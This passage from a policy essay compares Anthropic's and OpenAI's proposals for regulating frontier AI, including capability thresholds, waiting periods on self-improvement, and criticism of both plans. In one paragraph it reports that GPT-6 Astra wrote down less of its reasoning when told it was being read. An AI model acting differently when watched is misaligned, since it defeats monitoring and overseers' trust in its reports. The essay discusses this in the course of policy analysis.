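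5. Pacing the frontier. An agency, for which he names CAISI, would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

The first three principles move conformity assessment earlier, and the fifth is approval regulation. Approval regulation would give the government much more power than the FRONTIER Act, which lets it stop a model only in an emergency. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes any rule that would let companies escape liability by citing their compliance, as thezvi notes with approval.

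If the speed limit makes every model wait 90 days before it helps to build the next, there can be at most about four such generations a year. A 60-day wait allows up to six, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has now imposed on itself allows up to 26. For a company that takes six months to build each model, a wait of 60 to 90 days lengthens the cycle by at most a third to a half. If AI shortened that work to one month, the cycle would still last three to four months. The limit therefore slows development most, proportionally, when self-improvement is fastest. Amodei compares it to the control rods in a reactor.

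The waiting rule has two gaps. The old model keeps working on its successor while the new one waits. The wait also applies only to a "significantly more capable" model, so a developer could avoid it by introducing a series of slightly better ones. In addition, the rule limits the number of steps but not their size. This supports Andrew Yoon's complaint, reported by Common Dreams, that the waiting periods would still let the industry come dangerously close to full self-improvement. Freedom Bunker reports that in November METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI doing the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had blacked out most of the evidence METR found most informative.

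Amodei objects to a pause partly because of the rivalry with authoritarian states, but also because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely. His objection depends most on that last belief, and thezvi finds no argument for it in the essay. The belief is also in some tension with the fifth principle, because if no company could provide the safeguards for the next threshold, Amodei's own law would stop frontier development in the United States until one could.

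### OpenAI's answer

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a reply the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, even one that does what its developers intend. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards.

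OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, according to UA.News. Metrologists know how to solve this problem with a common text and an agreed procedure. To pass the first threshold, a model would have to be monitorable, meaning that people can follow what it is doing. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, might have failed a strict examination because it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

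The statement does not name an examiner. UA.News points out that it also doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. As written, it would have developers certify themselves against a threshold that the industry had agreed on. OpenAI was once more specific. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the one for atomic energy, that could inspect systems and demand audits. It also suggested limiting how much AI capability could grow each year, more than three years before Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit.

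OpenAI says it wants common rules because its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and because it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

### Too weak, or too convenient

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who want a ban, argue that judging models case by case will fail because scientists cannot reliably determine what a model might do later. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted by Common Dreams. That outcome is at the lax end of the approval table, and the limits of current tests make this the strongest objection to the plan. But the objection is to approving models on weak evidence. A regulator that admitted it could not predict what models might do could refuse them all, which would bring about the halt that Westover and Sheffield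 want.

A regulator might not dare to refuse. thezvi recalls that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own use, and doubts that any legal definition of a risk report could stop a company from doing only the minimum.

Other critics believe the plan would benefit Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, says that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow let incumbents shut out new competitors. He adds that Amodei, who says plenty about controlling AI, doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) reports that David Sacks calls such a regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicts that China will win while American companies wait for their models to be approved. Sacks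 says drug approvals take years, which is true of the whole process, but most of that time is spent on trials rather than on waiting for the regulator.

The more specific charge concerns thresholds. Amodei writes that the rules would apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Hot Air reproduces a complaint that Anthropic's draft legislation sets the threshold at 10²⁵ computing operations, when the largest models now use about 10²⁷. If so, the law would cover companies with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power. The same draft also drew criticism for regulating too little. According to Common Dreams' summary of Charlie Bullock's criticism, it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent, so it contradicted the essay published a month later. One of Anthropic's lobbyists has since promised to revise the draft.

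The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the capture theory, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, while the public is watching this debate and distrusts the industry. That is a fair point about how the law would begin, but it is weaker evidence about who will staff the agency in ten years. The two groups of critics could also both be right, since a rule that the leaders pass easily and newcomers cannot afford would be weak on safety and good for incumbents. Assigning evaluators at random would help with both problems. Anthropic's own June 2026 framework proposed a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

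Congress may take up some of this soon. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats gain control of both houses in January and that their leaders have called for a bill, though the White House may resist it.

### How standards cross borders

An American law would bind only American developers, but standards spread between countries more easily, partly because of trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members that regulate a product to base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002 the EU lost a case to Peru because it had reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, although the international food standard allowed other species to use the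 name with a qualifier.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, two governments accept each other's assessors, so a laboratory in the exporting country can test a product against the importing country's rules. Article 39 of the AI Act lets assessors from a country that has such an agreement with the EU do the work of a notified body. A large market's rules also spread to other countries without a treaty, since many companies would rather build one product to the strictest standard than several versions.

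None of this obliges a state to slow down. The trade agreement limits the rules that members choose to make, so a country with no AI rules complies with it. If anything, the agreement discourages a strict pass mark, because exporters can argue that the rule restricts trade more than its purpose requires. The agreement covers goods, but a chatbot on a foreign server is probably a service, and the duties on standards for services are looser. Mutual recognition helps only with products that cross a border, so a developer that trains a model and keeps it at home has nothing to certify.

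A country's promise to hold back its own AI development is a form of arms control. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that arms control also has a poor record, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty. It adds that American protection did more than the treaty to restrain allies. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Four is a modest failure by comparison, even if the treaty deserves only part of the credit.

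The leading nuclear powers supported the treaty, but a slowdown of AI has no comparable support. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. Later that month the US and Chinese governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it, but it leaves both governments free to continue training.
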